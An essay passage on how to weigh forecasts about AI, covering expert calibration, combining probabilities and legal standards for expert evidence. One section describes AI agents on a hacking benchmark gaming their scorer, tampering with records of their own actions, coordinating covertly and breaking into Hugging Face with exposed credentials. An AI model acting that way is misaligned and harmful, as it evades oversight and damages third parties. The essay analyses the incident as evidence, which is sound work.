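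Progress was fast in this period, which also affected how accurate the forecasts were. Forecasting halfway between two trends is sensible when it is unclear which will continue, and it would have worked better if progress had slowed. Company leaders have commercial reasons to promise rapid progress whatever the evidence, so their roughly accurate predictions during a fast period don't show that they would notice a slow one.

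Todd mostly compares central estimates with outcomes and does not score whole probability distributions. For three of his five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within the range he had given or seemed on course to do so. The other two predicted much slower progress than occurred.

The pattern still seems strong enough that anyone given a superforecaster's date for a new AI capability should probably move it earlier. The same correction doesn't work for forecasts of behaviour, because people who underestimate how soon AI will be able to hack a company may underestimate or overestimate how often it will choose to.

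### Omohundro's chess robot

One prediction about behaviour is old enough to compare with events in some detail. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would develop certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless the designers counteract them. His example was a robot built to play chess. In the published version (Omohundro, 2008), he wrote that without special precautions the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

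Omohundro argued that being turned off is a very bad outcome by a chess-playing robot's own standards, because it can then play no chess. He also argued that more computing power and energy help with almost any goal, and that an intelligent system will treat any barriers its designers put up as problems to solve. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, extends the argument to "almost every sufficiently powerful AI system".

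In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) examined Omohundro's prediction about AI drives as one of five predictions. Their analysis, which also appears in *AI prediction case study 5*, divides it into two claims. They considered it nearly certain that an ordinary AI design *could* develop these drives, because each step makes the system better at achieving its goal. They thought further assumptions were needed to claim that it very likely *would* develop them.

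One assumption is that humans should have the drives too, if any intelligent agent tends to develop them. But many people turn down powerful careers and make no effort to become more rational. A commenter objected that someone who gives up some rationality for pleasure is trading a means for an end, as the theory would predict. That seems right, but it also shows how hard it is to find human behaviour that would count against the theory.

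Another assumption is that agents will come to follow expected utility theory, which Yudkowsky also relied on. Omohundro argued that an agent that departs from the theory can be exploited, and will therefore reform itself. Armstrong and colleagues replied that such an agent may lose very little in practice. People fall for extended warranties, but they don't usually lose money repeatedly to the same trick. An agent might also fear that turning itself into a strict maximiser would destroy something it values.

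They also noted that any sequence of decisions maximises *some* utility function, however obscure. The theory therefore makes no predictions until someone specifies what kind of goals the system has.

### What the agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a specific weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves it got in. Its designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into that way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and had turned off the filters that normally block hacking.

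METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. One discovered that it could leave messages for others in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board. Within hours they had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task.

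The agents had read the benchmark's published description and concluded that the scorer would check how they had found the flag, so they didn't simply submit the answers. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it by swapping the target programs for easier ones, tampering with the records of their own actions and looking for information about the scorer. Some found login credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the internet, and about 700 agents joined an attack on the company to look for records of earlier ExploitGym runs.

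METR had AI analysts read the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most agents had several motives:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
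| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60% of the agents, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or records. METR's investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully, and found the two motives hard to tell apart. They did most of the analysis with GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents involved and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

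Some agents gave up their own chance of success to help the others. The group needed volunteers to end their runs early so that it could find out what the scorer did after an agent submitted its answer. Other agents pressed potential volunteers to agree, often by pointing out that a volunteer had already seen a stolen flag and would fail anyway. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, then reasoned that its utility might already be near zero and decided that "sacrifice" was rational.

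In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), who was one of METR's investigators, lists five things she had wrong when she began investigating. She had thought a few agents had broken out separately to steal answer keys, and had not expected them to help each other at their own expense.

### How much credit the 2008 prediction deserves

Omohundro's wording contains several predictions, and some were more accurate than others. Someone who remembers only the main claim, that AI systems would break into other machines, could say that he was right 18 years in advance.

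| Omohundro's prediction | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Break into other machines | About 700 attacked Hugging Face |
| Treat barriers as problems to solve | They worked around their isolation and the rules of the task |
| Acquire resources without regard for others | 66 of the 100 wanted infrastructure or credentials, though one held back from deleting or rebooting Hugging Face's machines |
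| Make copies of itself | This was not among the motives METR counted |
| Resist being turned off | Some agreed to end their own runs |
| Protect its measure of success from corruption | Most wanted to learn about the scorer, largely in order to fool it |

A listener deciding how much credit to give the prediction can begin with what it ruled out. It ruled out a "sufficiently" advanced system that, without special precautions, pursued a harmless goal and left other people's computers alone. It also had no date. Years of harmless chatbots therefore could not refute it, since they might have been too weak or their designers might have taken enough care.

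Next, she can ask what people with other theories would have expected. Omohundro was arguing against the idea that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a break-in under these conditions had a 60% chance if his theory was right and a 5% chance if the harmless-goals view was right. The likelihood ratio is then 12 to 1 in favour of his theory.

But someone could also have predicted a break-in from the details of the exercise. OpenAI had told the agents to hack, given many of them impossible tasks and turned off the filters. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases. If someone who knew all this but had no theory of drives would have put the chance of a break-in at 50%, the ratio is only 1.2 to 1. The break-in is therefore strong evidence for Omohundro's view over the view that a harmless goal is enough,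 but very weak evidence for it over a prediction based on the details of the test.

The motives fit another rival view better. Researchers such as Christiano worry that models learn to pursue high scores for their own sake because training rewards them for scoring well. If so, agents given impossible tasks would try to fool the scorer. Omohundro had expected almost all systems to protect their measure of success. He discussed exceptions, such as a robot told to maximize its internal count of wins, which could raise the number without playing. He described the mechanism correctly but thought it would be unusual.

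The volunteers are harder to interpret. Omohundro's robot resists being turned off only because that would stop it winning, so an agent that expects to fail anyway has little reason to protect itself. That explains why some agents didn't mind stopping, but not why they would help others. A defender of Omohundro's argument could answer that the agents sacrificed themselves because they shared a goal of getting as many agents as possible past the scorer. But the defender would have chosen that goal after seeing the behaviour, and as Armstrong and colleagues pointed out, some goal will fit any behaviour. We should credit the explanation only if it also predicts how the agents act next time, for instance that they will stop volunteering when the others have nothing to gain.

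ExploitGym also did not test whether agents resist when *people* try to switch them off, so that part of the prediction needs different evidence.

Omohundro deserves substantial credit for predicting the broad pattern, but little for the details. An innocuous-sounding aim, in this case passing a test, led capable systems to treat security and other people's property as obstacles. Readers of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong reached a similar view. One wrote that people had predicted ruthless, deceptive behaviour long ago, but admitted to having had no accurate picture of specifics such as agents recruiting one another for sacrifice.

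Cotra has since made a forecast with a clearer deadline. In August 2026 she wrote that within six months leading agents would probably be able to keep a hidden, unauthorised operation going inside an AI company. This forecast of capability could be hard to score. If nobody has found such an operation by the end of February 2027, the agents may have been unable to set one up, may not have tried, or may have hidden it well.

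### AI forecasters and unusual questions

AI systems are now excellent forecasters, at least on the kinds of questions usually used in forecasting tournaments. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best humans on ForecastBench, an ongoing forecasting test, and in the Metaculus Cup, a tournament. The strongest are specialised systems from forecasting companies, and general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind.

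A team that wants a forecast about AI behaviour could therefore ask one of these systems, which is much cheaper than hiring superforecasters for several weeks. Whether the team should trust the answer depends on how well the system's forecasting skill carries over to unusual questions.

Conditional questions, such as how likely a takeover is if companies slow down, are one example. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought that AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions. The institute is working on a new test.

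Even a perfect conditional forecast may not show what effect an action would have. Suppose companies slow AI development mainly when they see alarming behaviour. Takeovers could then be more common after slowdowns than without them, even if every slowdown reduced the risk. A forecaster would have to compare cases that were equally alarming beforehand. An AI system can do this by estimating the probability of every combination of the relevant circumstances, but ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations. Alexander knows of no studies of how well this method works.

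The outcomes are hard to check as well, because nobody can rerun history with one decision changed. The institute's solution is to have AI systems forecast games of *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play on many times to see what difference it makes. Success would show that an AI forecaster can separate cause from coincidence in a world with fixed rules, though it might still struggle to do so in the real world.

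The leading models that Chen and colleagues questioned directly did poorly on misalignment. But those were general models without a specialised forecasting system, so a dedicated forecaster might do better. Wen and colleagues' results suggest that training on past outcomes could help a great deal.

AI forecasters have caught up with humans, but according to Alexander, top forecasters of both kinds have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, he says, they put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year at only 5%. When an AI forecaster and a panel of superforecasters agree on a question about AI, their answers therefore count for much less than two independent opinions.

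## Deciding how much weight to give a forecast without stated reasons

How good a forecast needs to be before someone acts on it depends partly on who bears the consequences. People deciding for themselves only need it to be useful evidence, while a court or government that acts on it has to justify the decision to the people affected.

### Treating the forecast as evidence

A listener can treat an expert's warning much like a smoke alarm, and ask how often it goes off when there is a fire and how often when there isn't. Suppose an expert warns about deception in 60% of the fine-tuning runs that go on to produce it, and in 20% of the runs that don't. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, and the listener multiplies his own odds by it:

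new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If he gave deception a 5% chance before the warning, his odds were 1 to 19. The warning raises them to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 such runs, 50 produce deception, and the expert warns about 30 of them. She also warns about 190 of the other 950, so 30 of her 220 warnings, or about 14%, are right.

If she reviews a run and doesn't warn him, her silence is also evidence. She stays silent in 40% of bad cases and 80% of good ones, so this halves his odds of a bad case and lowers his probability from 5% to 2.6%.

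He has not needed the fine-tuning researcher's reasons, but he hasn't used her probability of 70% either. He should adopt it if she is well calibrated and knows everything he knows, but not if he knows something she may have missed. Suppose 22% of runs go bad, and the runs to which she gives 70% go bad 70% of the time. Her forecast then moves the odds from 22:78 to 70:30, a likelihood ratio of about 8. If he has a separate reason to think this run unusually safe and started at 5%, multiplying his odds by 8 raises his probability to about 30%.

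But if she had already allowed for his reason, he has counted it twice and should say 70%. Stated reasons show a listener what the forecaster took into account. Without them, he has to ask whether she knew about the particular thing that reassures him.

### When a second expert agrees

Suppose a second expert, with the same 60% and 20% rates, also warns about the run. If he reached his view independently, the listener can multiply the odds by three again, which gives 9 to 19, or about 32%. If he is repeating what the first expert told him, the listener should stay at 14%.

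Most cases fall between these. Let *c* be the share of cases in which the second expert just repeats the first. The likelihood ratio of his agreement is then

(*c* + 0.6(1 − *c*)) / (*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*))

If he copies half the time, this is 0.8/0.6, or about 1.3, and the listener should move from 14% to only 17%. So even occasional copying removes much of the value of a second opinion. But if the second expert disagrees by not warning after the first one has, he can't have been copying, so the listener should give his silence full weight and move down to 7%.

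Experts can also rely on the same evidence without listening to each other. Zvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* describes many people revising their forecasts of AI capabilities in November 2026 after METR reported on progress inside Anthropic. Christiano and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, both published new forecasts. If the report was misleading, it may have misled all of them in the same direction. To find out how much a second forecast adds, a listener can ask the second forecaster what he believed before hearing the first forecast and what evidence he has looked at that the first forecaster hasn't.

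### When nobody has measured the rates

For most experts, nobody knows the two percentages, and a short record is weaker evidence of them than it seems. Suppose the fine-tuning researcher has reviewed 40 runs, nine of which went bad, and she warned about five of those nine and six of the other 31. The ratio of the two rates is 2.9, but with so few runs the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 7. A listener who put the chance of a bad run at 5% before hearing her warning should then raise it, but the right figure could be anywhere between 6% and 28%.

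He still needs a number to act on. A common correction is to add one imaginary case with a warning and one without to each group. Her rates become 6/11 and 7/33, and their ratio of 2.6 raises his estimate to 12%. If she had no record at all, the correction would make both rates 1/2 and their ratio 1, so her warning would not change his estimate.

That may be too harsh on someone with relevant training. Perhaps he thinks she is equally likely to have the 60% and 20% rates or to be an alarmist who warns about 80% of all runs, good or bad. He should average the rates, which gives 70% for bad runs and 50% for good ones, so the likelihood ratio is 1.4 and he moves from 5% to 7%. (Averaging the ratios of 3 and 1 would give 2, which is too high.) The warning also makes her more likely to be an alarmist, since alarmists warn more often. The chance that she has the skill falls from 50% to 22%, so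 her next warning, about another run, should move him even less.

The false alarm rate is usually the more useful rate to find out. Cutting it from 20% to 10% would raise the ratio from 3 to 6, while catching every case of deception would raise it only to 5. People tend to remember warnings that came true, so a colleague may have to look through old messages to see how often she gave warnings. If deception is rare, the share of all runs she warns about will be close to her false alarm rate.

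A listener would have to make up both rates for a takeover forecast like Christiano's, so the answer would mostly reflect how much he already trusted Christiano.

### Weighting experts by how they answer test questions

Roger Cooke's "classical model", which he developed in the late 1980s, gives more weight to experts who do well on a test and doesn't require them to give reasons for their forecasts. Analysts have used it for volcanoes, nuclear safety and melting ice sheets. Each expert answers test questions, often about ten, from the same field before making the forecasts that the analyst needs. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

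For each question, an expert gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. For instance, the fine-tuning researcher could estimate how many percentage points a failure rate rose in each of ten runs whose results she hasn't seen.

If she judges her uncertainty well, the truth should fall below her lowest number 5% of the time, in each of the two middle intervals 45% of the time, and above her highest number 5% of the time. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the formula that compares these expected shares *p* with the actual shares *s* over *N* questions:

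*T* = 2*N* × the sum of *s* ln(*s*/*p*) over the four intervals

The analyst converts *T* into a score for statistical accuracy, which is roughly the probability that an expert who judged her uncertainty perfectly would do at least this badly by luck. (Technically, it is a p-value from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.) With ten questions and answers split evenly around her middle number, the scores are:

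| Answers outside her 90% range | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.002 |

A second score, for informativeness, rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by giving ranges wide enough to cover almost any outcome. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores. The analyst can also set a minimum accuracy, below which experts get no weight, and chooses the minimum that gives the combined panel the best score.

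In practice, accuracy matters far more than narrowness because it varies so much between experts. Colson and Cooke (2017) found in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that the best expert's accuracy score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's in the same study. In Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi's *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (2019), only 133 of 516 experts passed a simple accuracy test at the 5% level.

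### Does the weighting work?

Analysts consult experts mainly when the truth is hard to observe, so they can rarely check a panel's actual forecasts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, therefore set the experts' weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the panel on the rest. Weighted panels got a better combined score than equally weighted ones in 42 of 49 studies. They scored better because their ranges were narrower, although their average accuracy was slightly worse (0.43 against 0.54, where a perfectly accurate expert would average 0.5).

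They also looked at how accurate the panels' central estimates were. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The correct number was 200. The experts' central estimates averaged 533, but when the analysts combined the experts' full ranges and took the midpoint, they got close to 200, with or without weights.

Across all the studies, averaging middle numbers produced 1.65 times the error of the weighted panels and 1.46 times the error of combining full ranges with equal weights. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for ranges and combining them properly. This requires no test questions, so someone who can't test a group of forecasters can still get much of the benefit.

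Giving experts different weights only makes sense if the differences in their accuracy aren't just luck. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers among the experts on each panel, creating 1,000 new panels per study. If the differences were luck, the real panel's average accuracy should have beaten 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked whether the method gives experts a reason to be honest on every question. The table above shows that an expert who feels certain that all ten answers fall within her ranges could raise her score from 0.55 to 0.83 by deliberately missing two. Colson and Cooke reply that the scores reward honesty in the long run, but ten questions are too few for that to apply.

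Clemen also asked whether the weights help on questions that the analyst didn't use to set them. Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen had raised. Clemen left out one test question at a time and found that weighted panels did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, then none across 40. Colson and Cooke argue that this kind of test is biased against weighting. Leaving out a question that an expert answered badly raises her weight, and the test then applies that higher weight to the question she got wrong. Their objection is fair, and their own test partly avoids the problem by leaving out several questions at once.

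The weights for any particular panel can still be very unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions. When the analysts calculated weights from different sets of 13 questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one set. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the set. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their tests support the method in general but not a specific set of weights.

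Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, think that weighting experts' judgments unequally is unlikely to help much, because expertise is so hard to measure validly. Economists have similarly found that combining statistical forecasts using weights estimated from past errors often does no better than taking a simple average.

The newest criticism is that test questions can overlap, just as experts' judgments can. If all ten questions concern one family of AI models, and that family proves unusually deceptive, a good forecaster may miss several answers because of one surprise. In Calleo's simulations, the usual test wrongly failed up to 68% of well-calibrated experts when it should have failed 5%. Calleo estimates that in three real studies, 18 to 21 questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Some of the 383 experts who failed the accuracy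 test may therefore have been better forecasters than their results suggested.

Testing seems most worthwhile when a panel may contain someone very good or very bad. In the ice sheet paper's collection of studies, performance-weighted panels scored about 2.1 times as well as equally weighted ones when the best expert's accuracy was above 0.5, but only 1.2 times as well otherwise. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) tried Cooke's weights on panels of language models and found the clearest benefit when some panel members were unreliable. Simple averaging was competitive when every model was strong.

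Past fine-tuning runs could supply plenty of suitable test questions. Analysts don't yet have such tests for AI risk more broadly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives experts simple calibration exercises as practice and has superforecasters question the experts' reasons. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, lists checking such estimates against known outcomes as a key unresolved problem.

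### Combining Kokotajlo's odds with Erdil's

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. They disagreed about whether AI will soon improve itself so fast that it becomes more capable than any human expert. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) puts Erdil's probability of such an "intelligence explosion" before 2029 at around 20% and Kokotajlo's above 50%. These forecasts are about capability rather than behaviour, but they show how much the method of combining forecasts can matter.

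In the interview itself, Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years, which run until November 2029. If the risk is the same every month, that means only about 7–14% before 2029. The table takes Kokotajlo's figure as exactly 50%, and tries both ends of Erdil's range as he stated it:

| Way of combining | 50% and 20% | 50% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 35% | 30% |
| Average, trusting Kokotajlo three times as much | 43% | 40% |
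| Average, trusting Erdil three times as much | 28% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 33% | 25% |
| Independent evidence, starting from 10% | 69% | 50% |

An average makes sense for a listener who thinks that one of the two forecasters is right but doesn't know which. The geometric mean of the odds is the square root of their product. For forecasts of 50% and 20%, the odds are 1 and 0.25, so the combined odds are 0.5, or a probability of 33%. An advantage of this method is that the listener can combine the forecasts before or after new evidence arrives and get the same result. If both forecasters see something that quadruples their odds, combining their new odds gives the same answer as quadrupling the combined odds. With an average, the two answers differ unless the listener also gives more weight to whoever expected the evidence.

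The two methods give similar answers here, but very different ones when forecasts differ by orders of magnitude, as estimates of extinction risk do. The average of 10% and 0.01% is about 5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 0.3%. When small probabilities differ this much, the highest mostly determines the average, even if only one person in a large group gave it.

In the last row, the listener starts at 10% and treats each forecast as separate evidence. Since both forecasts are well above 10%, he ends up at 69%, higher than either of them. But the two men follow the same public debate about the same models, so the listener is counting shared evidence twice. His 69% would be reasonable if they had seen completely different evidence.

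Averaging dates or ranges causes a different problem. Cooke and colleagues give the example of two experts, one with a 90% range of 0 to 1 and the other with a 90% range of 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts think is almost certainly wrong. Combining the full distributions leaves most of the probability near 0 to 1 and 10 to 11, where the experts put it.

Adding more forecasters would help, but perhaps less than people hope. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found that a few errors in experts' estimates are so large that the average may not stabilize as the panel grows.

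Kokotajlo and Erdil also gave reasons, so a listener doesn't have to combine their numbers blindly. Erdil doubts that AI systems could keep improving each other for long with a fixed amount of computing power, and thinks the evidence is too thin to be confident that they could. Kokotajlo thinks AI research will probably be fully automated in 2027 and that progress will then accelerate, most likely by a lot. A listener can look for evidence about this disagreement, which may help more than any formula for combining the forecasts. If a precaution is worth taking at any probability above 5%, both forecasts justify it, so the listener doesn't need to choose between them.

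### What American courts ask of experts

Courts regularly rule against people because of what an expert says, and American federal courts have developed detailed rules about when an expert's opinion is good enough. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the judge decides whether a jury may hear it.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), two families claimed that a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Supreme Court told judges to check whether scientific testimony is reliable. It suggested asking whether anyone has tested the theory, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often the method gives wrong answers, what standards control its use and whether the field generally accepts it.

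In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician blamed workplace chemicals for his lung cancer. His experts relied partly on studies of infant mice given massive doses. According to ELR's *General Elec. Co. v. Joiner*, the Court held that the judge could reject these studies because they were so unlike the electrician's situation. A judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's *ipse dixit* (bare word). According to JD Supra, a legal news site, this softened the earlier *Daubert* rule that judges should look only at an expert's methods, not the conclusions.

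*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) is the legal case closest to the problem of intuitive forecasts. An engineer had examined a burst tyre, largely by sight and touch, and concluded that it was defective, though it was badly worn and had poorly repaired punctures. The US Supreme Court ruled that judges must check expertise based on experience as well as science, and upheld the decision to exclude his testimony. It accepted that such skill can be real, and gave the example of a perfume tester who can tell 140 odours apart at a sniff. It suggested that a judge might ask whether others in the trade would accept the tester's preparation.

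The committee responsible for Rule 702 amended it in 2000 to reflect these cases. In its official note, the committee said that witnesses who rely mainly on experience must explain how it leads to their conclusion, why it is a sufficient basis and how they applied it reliably to the facts (govinfo, 2023). The judge cannot simply take the expert's word for it. An amendment in December 2023 clarified that whoever calls the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's requirements (IADC, 2023).

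The "more likely than not" standard applies to those requirements, not to the expert's prediction. A witness could reliably establish that something has a 15% chance of happening.

The fine-tuning researcher could probably qualify as an expert, because practical experience is enough in many fields. A judge would exclude her opinion if she could say only that the run looked bad to her, but would be more likely to admit it if she could say which of her 40 earlier runs this one resembled and how often she had been wrong. Christiano gives far more reasons than that. A judge applying *Joiner* might let him describe the Hugging Face break-in and how training rewards cheating, but still find too large a gap between that evidence and a particular probability of takeover.

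Legislators don't have to follow Rule 702, and they often must act on evidence that no court would accept. But the reason for the rule applies to them too, since people who lose money or freedom because of an expert's opinion should have some way to challenge it.

### Narayanan and Kapoor against using extinction estimates in policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar demand of governments in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024, reissued October 2026). They argue that a state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who rely on a probability have to be able to explain it to the public, and they can't do that unless the forecaster has explained it to them. Their example is a ban on releasing open AI models, which would place a definite burden on some people in order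 to reduce a speculative risk.

They see three ways a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic. One is an inductive estimate, which relies on past cases, as in car insurance. They think the comparisons proposed for extinction from AI, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, are no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A deductive estimate relies on a trusted model. In one story, Sherlock Holmes gives exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a thief, having worked out that the man is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts. Scientists can make similar estimates for asteroids. They can extrapolate from thousands of observed small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and use nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has an equivalent model of how AI companies and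 governments will behave.

That leaves subjective estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A forecaster's good record could still be a reason to trust such an estimate, but they argue that we can't tell from records who is good at judging tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never gives a forecast below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, reliably identifying the better one would take around a hundred million forecasts using the logarithmic score and around a trillion using the Brier score.

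Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill does. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough with the logarithmic score, and only around a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Overestimation of small risks can therefore be detected, though with difficulty. Forecasts of extinction still can't be tested this way, because nobody has a thousand comparable questions about AI destroying humanity.

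Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Combining many forecasts won't correct a bias that most of the forecasters share. Even a modest error could have large effects, because a 1% estimate can seem to justify stopping AI development when billions of lives are at stake.

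Their claim is narrower than the title might suggest. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and don't object to companies or other private decision-makers using estimates of extinction risk. In the 2026 preface, they add that they don't think forecasters intend to mislead anyone, and that Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's panel on AI progress. They are addressing policymakers, who may assume that a probability came from a validated method.

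### Replies to Narayanan and Kapoor

Molly Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replied in 2024 that everybody in the debate is already making forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is "negligible" and that are compatible with a range of estimates, but they don't say what range. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much.

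She gives the example of two people, one who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The first, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would raise their estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who gives it an 80% chance, would raise theirs to only 10.2%. Readers can see from these numbers how differently the two view the world.

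The first person's numbers can't all be right. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand risk, already contributes one in 100,000, which is ten times the total risk this person started with. Hickman presumably didn't intend this, but it helps her case, because nobody could have found the mistake if the first person had said only that the risk was tiny and would become somewhat less tiny.

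Her other main example is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the weeks before it, some commentators wrote that Russia probably or definitely wouldn't attack, while President Biden called an attack a distinct possibility. The Metaculus community's probability of an invasion rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, so a reader could quickly see that the danger was growing. Russia invaded on 24 February. She argues that changes in estimates of AI risk could be informative in the same way, and that people who are repeatedly surprised by AI progress deserve less trust when they dismiss it.

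These are good arguments for stating probabilities, but weaker ones for basing policy on them. The Ukraine forecast is a single success, which she picked knowing the result. It also concerned an event weeks away, when troops were visibly gathering. Changes in a forecast are useful only if the forecasters are responding to relevant evidence, and they could all raise their estimates of extinction because the mood among them had changed.

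A reader who commented on the original essay raised a different objection. If nobody can estimate the risk, the reader argued, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary. The reader was happy with policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to also help if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main defence is that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom. They say they would examine low estimates just as closely if those were used to justify restrictions. This principle is reasonable for a ban on something that affects only the people who choose to do it. But if AI development carries a serious risk of catastrophe, the companies are imposing that risk on everyone else without their agreement. Societies don't always put the burden on the regulator. American law, for instance,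 requires a drug company to show that a new drug is safe before selling it. Whether AI should be treated like a new drug or like free speech is a political question that unreliable forecasts can't settle. So Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the estimates is much stronger than their case against restricting AI.

Another commenter pointed out that governments can't choose a policy from the probability of extinction alone, even if it is accurate, because they need to know how much the policy would change it. For asteroids, one can estimate the risk if nobody does anything, but AI has no such baseline because companies work on controlling their systems anyway, as part of making a product people will buy.

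### Why a forecast can persuade a person and still not justify a law

A forecast can be a good reason to change one's own plans and still be a poor basis for restricting other people's. Suppose the listener runs the team about to start the fine-tuning run. Extra tests that would certainly catch deception take two days, and he thinks missing it would set the team back 20. The tests are worth running if deception is more than 10% likely. At 5% he would skip them, but the expert's warning has raised his estimate to 14%, so he should run them. He has to explain the decision only to his own team, and if he trusts her too much, they lose two days.

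Now suppose a regulator wants to use the same warning to ban every company from doing similar runs. The companies may start from a different probability, have never worked with the expert and can't check her 60% and 20% rates. Those rates might also change once her warnings had legal force. Rival companies and campaigners would have reasons to lobby her, and she might start warning at the slightest doubt to avoid blame for a disaster. If her false alarm rate rose from 20% to 50%, the likelihood ratio would fall to 1.2, and her warning would raise a 5% probability only to 6%.

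However, an expert who can't give reasons shouldn't always fail a public test. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court ruled that a drug-sniffing dog's alert can justify searching a car if the dog has performed well in controlled tests and the defendant has a chance to challenge that evidence. The dog can't explain its alert, but the search is defensible because other people can examine how often the dog is right.

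An intuitive forecaster of fine-tuning runs could meet that kind of standard. Independent testers could give her a few hundred datasets, some dangerous and some harmless, and publish her error rates along with the answers. Companies could then dispute the tests, even if she gave no reasons for them to dispute. Nobody can test a forecaster of AI takeover this way, so public decisions about takeover have to depend on evidence and arguments that other people can assess.

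How much justification a government needs should also depend on what it plans to do. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that explanations matter most when a policy's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. A bare warning from several experienced researchers seems enough to justify paying for an investigation, and perhaps requiring companies to test for deception and keep the results, but it is not enough to justify shutting a company down. Mandatory testing would also produce the records regulators need to find out whose warnings deserve attention.

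## Deciding whether to withhold a forecast

A forecaster can also decide to withhold a forecast. Whether the fine-tuning researcher should keep her 70% to herself depends first on what kind of answer people want. Protezione Civile (2009), the report of an international commission that met in L'Aquila, Italy, after an earthquake there, distinguishes a prediction that an earthquake will or won't happen from a forecast that gives its probability. Forecasters should sometimes refuse to answer when they have to say yes or no, but they need a stronger reason to refuse when they can give a probability.

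### When to refuse a yes-or-no question

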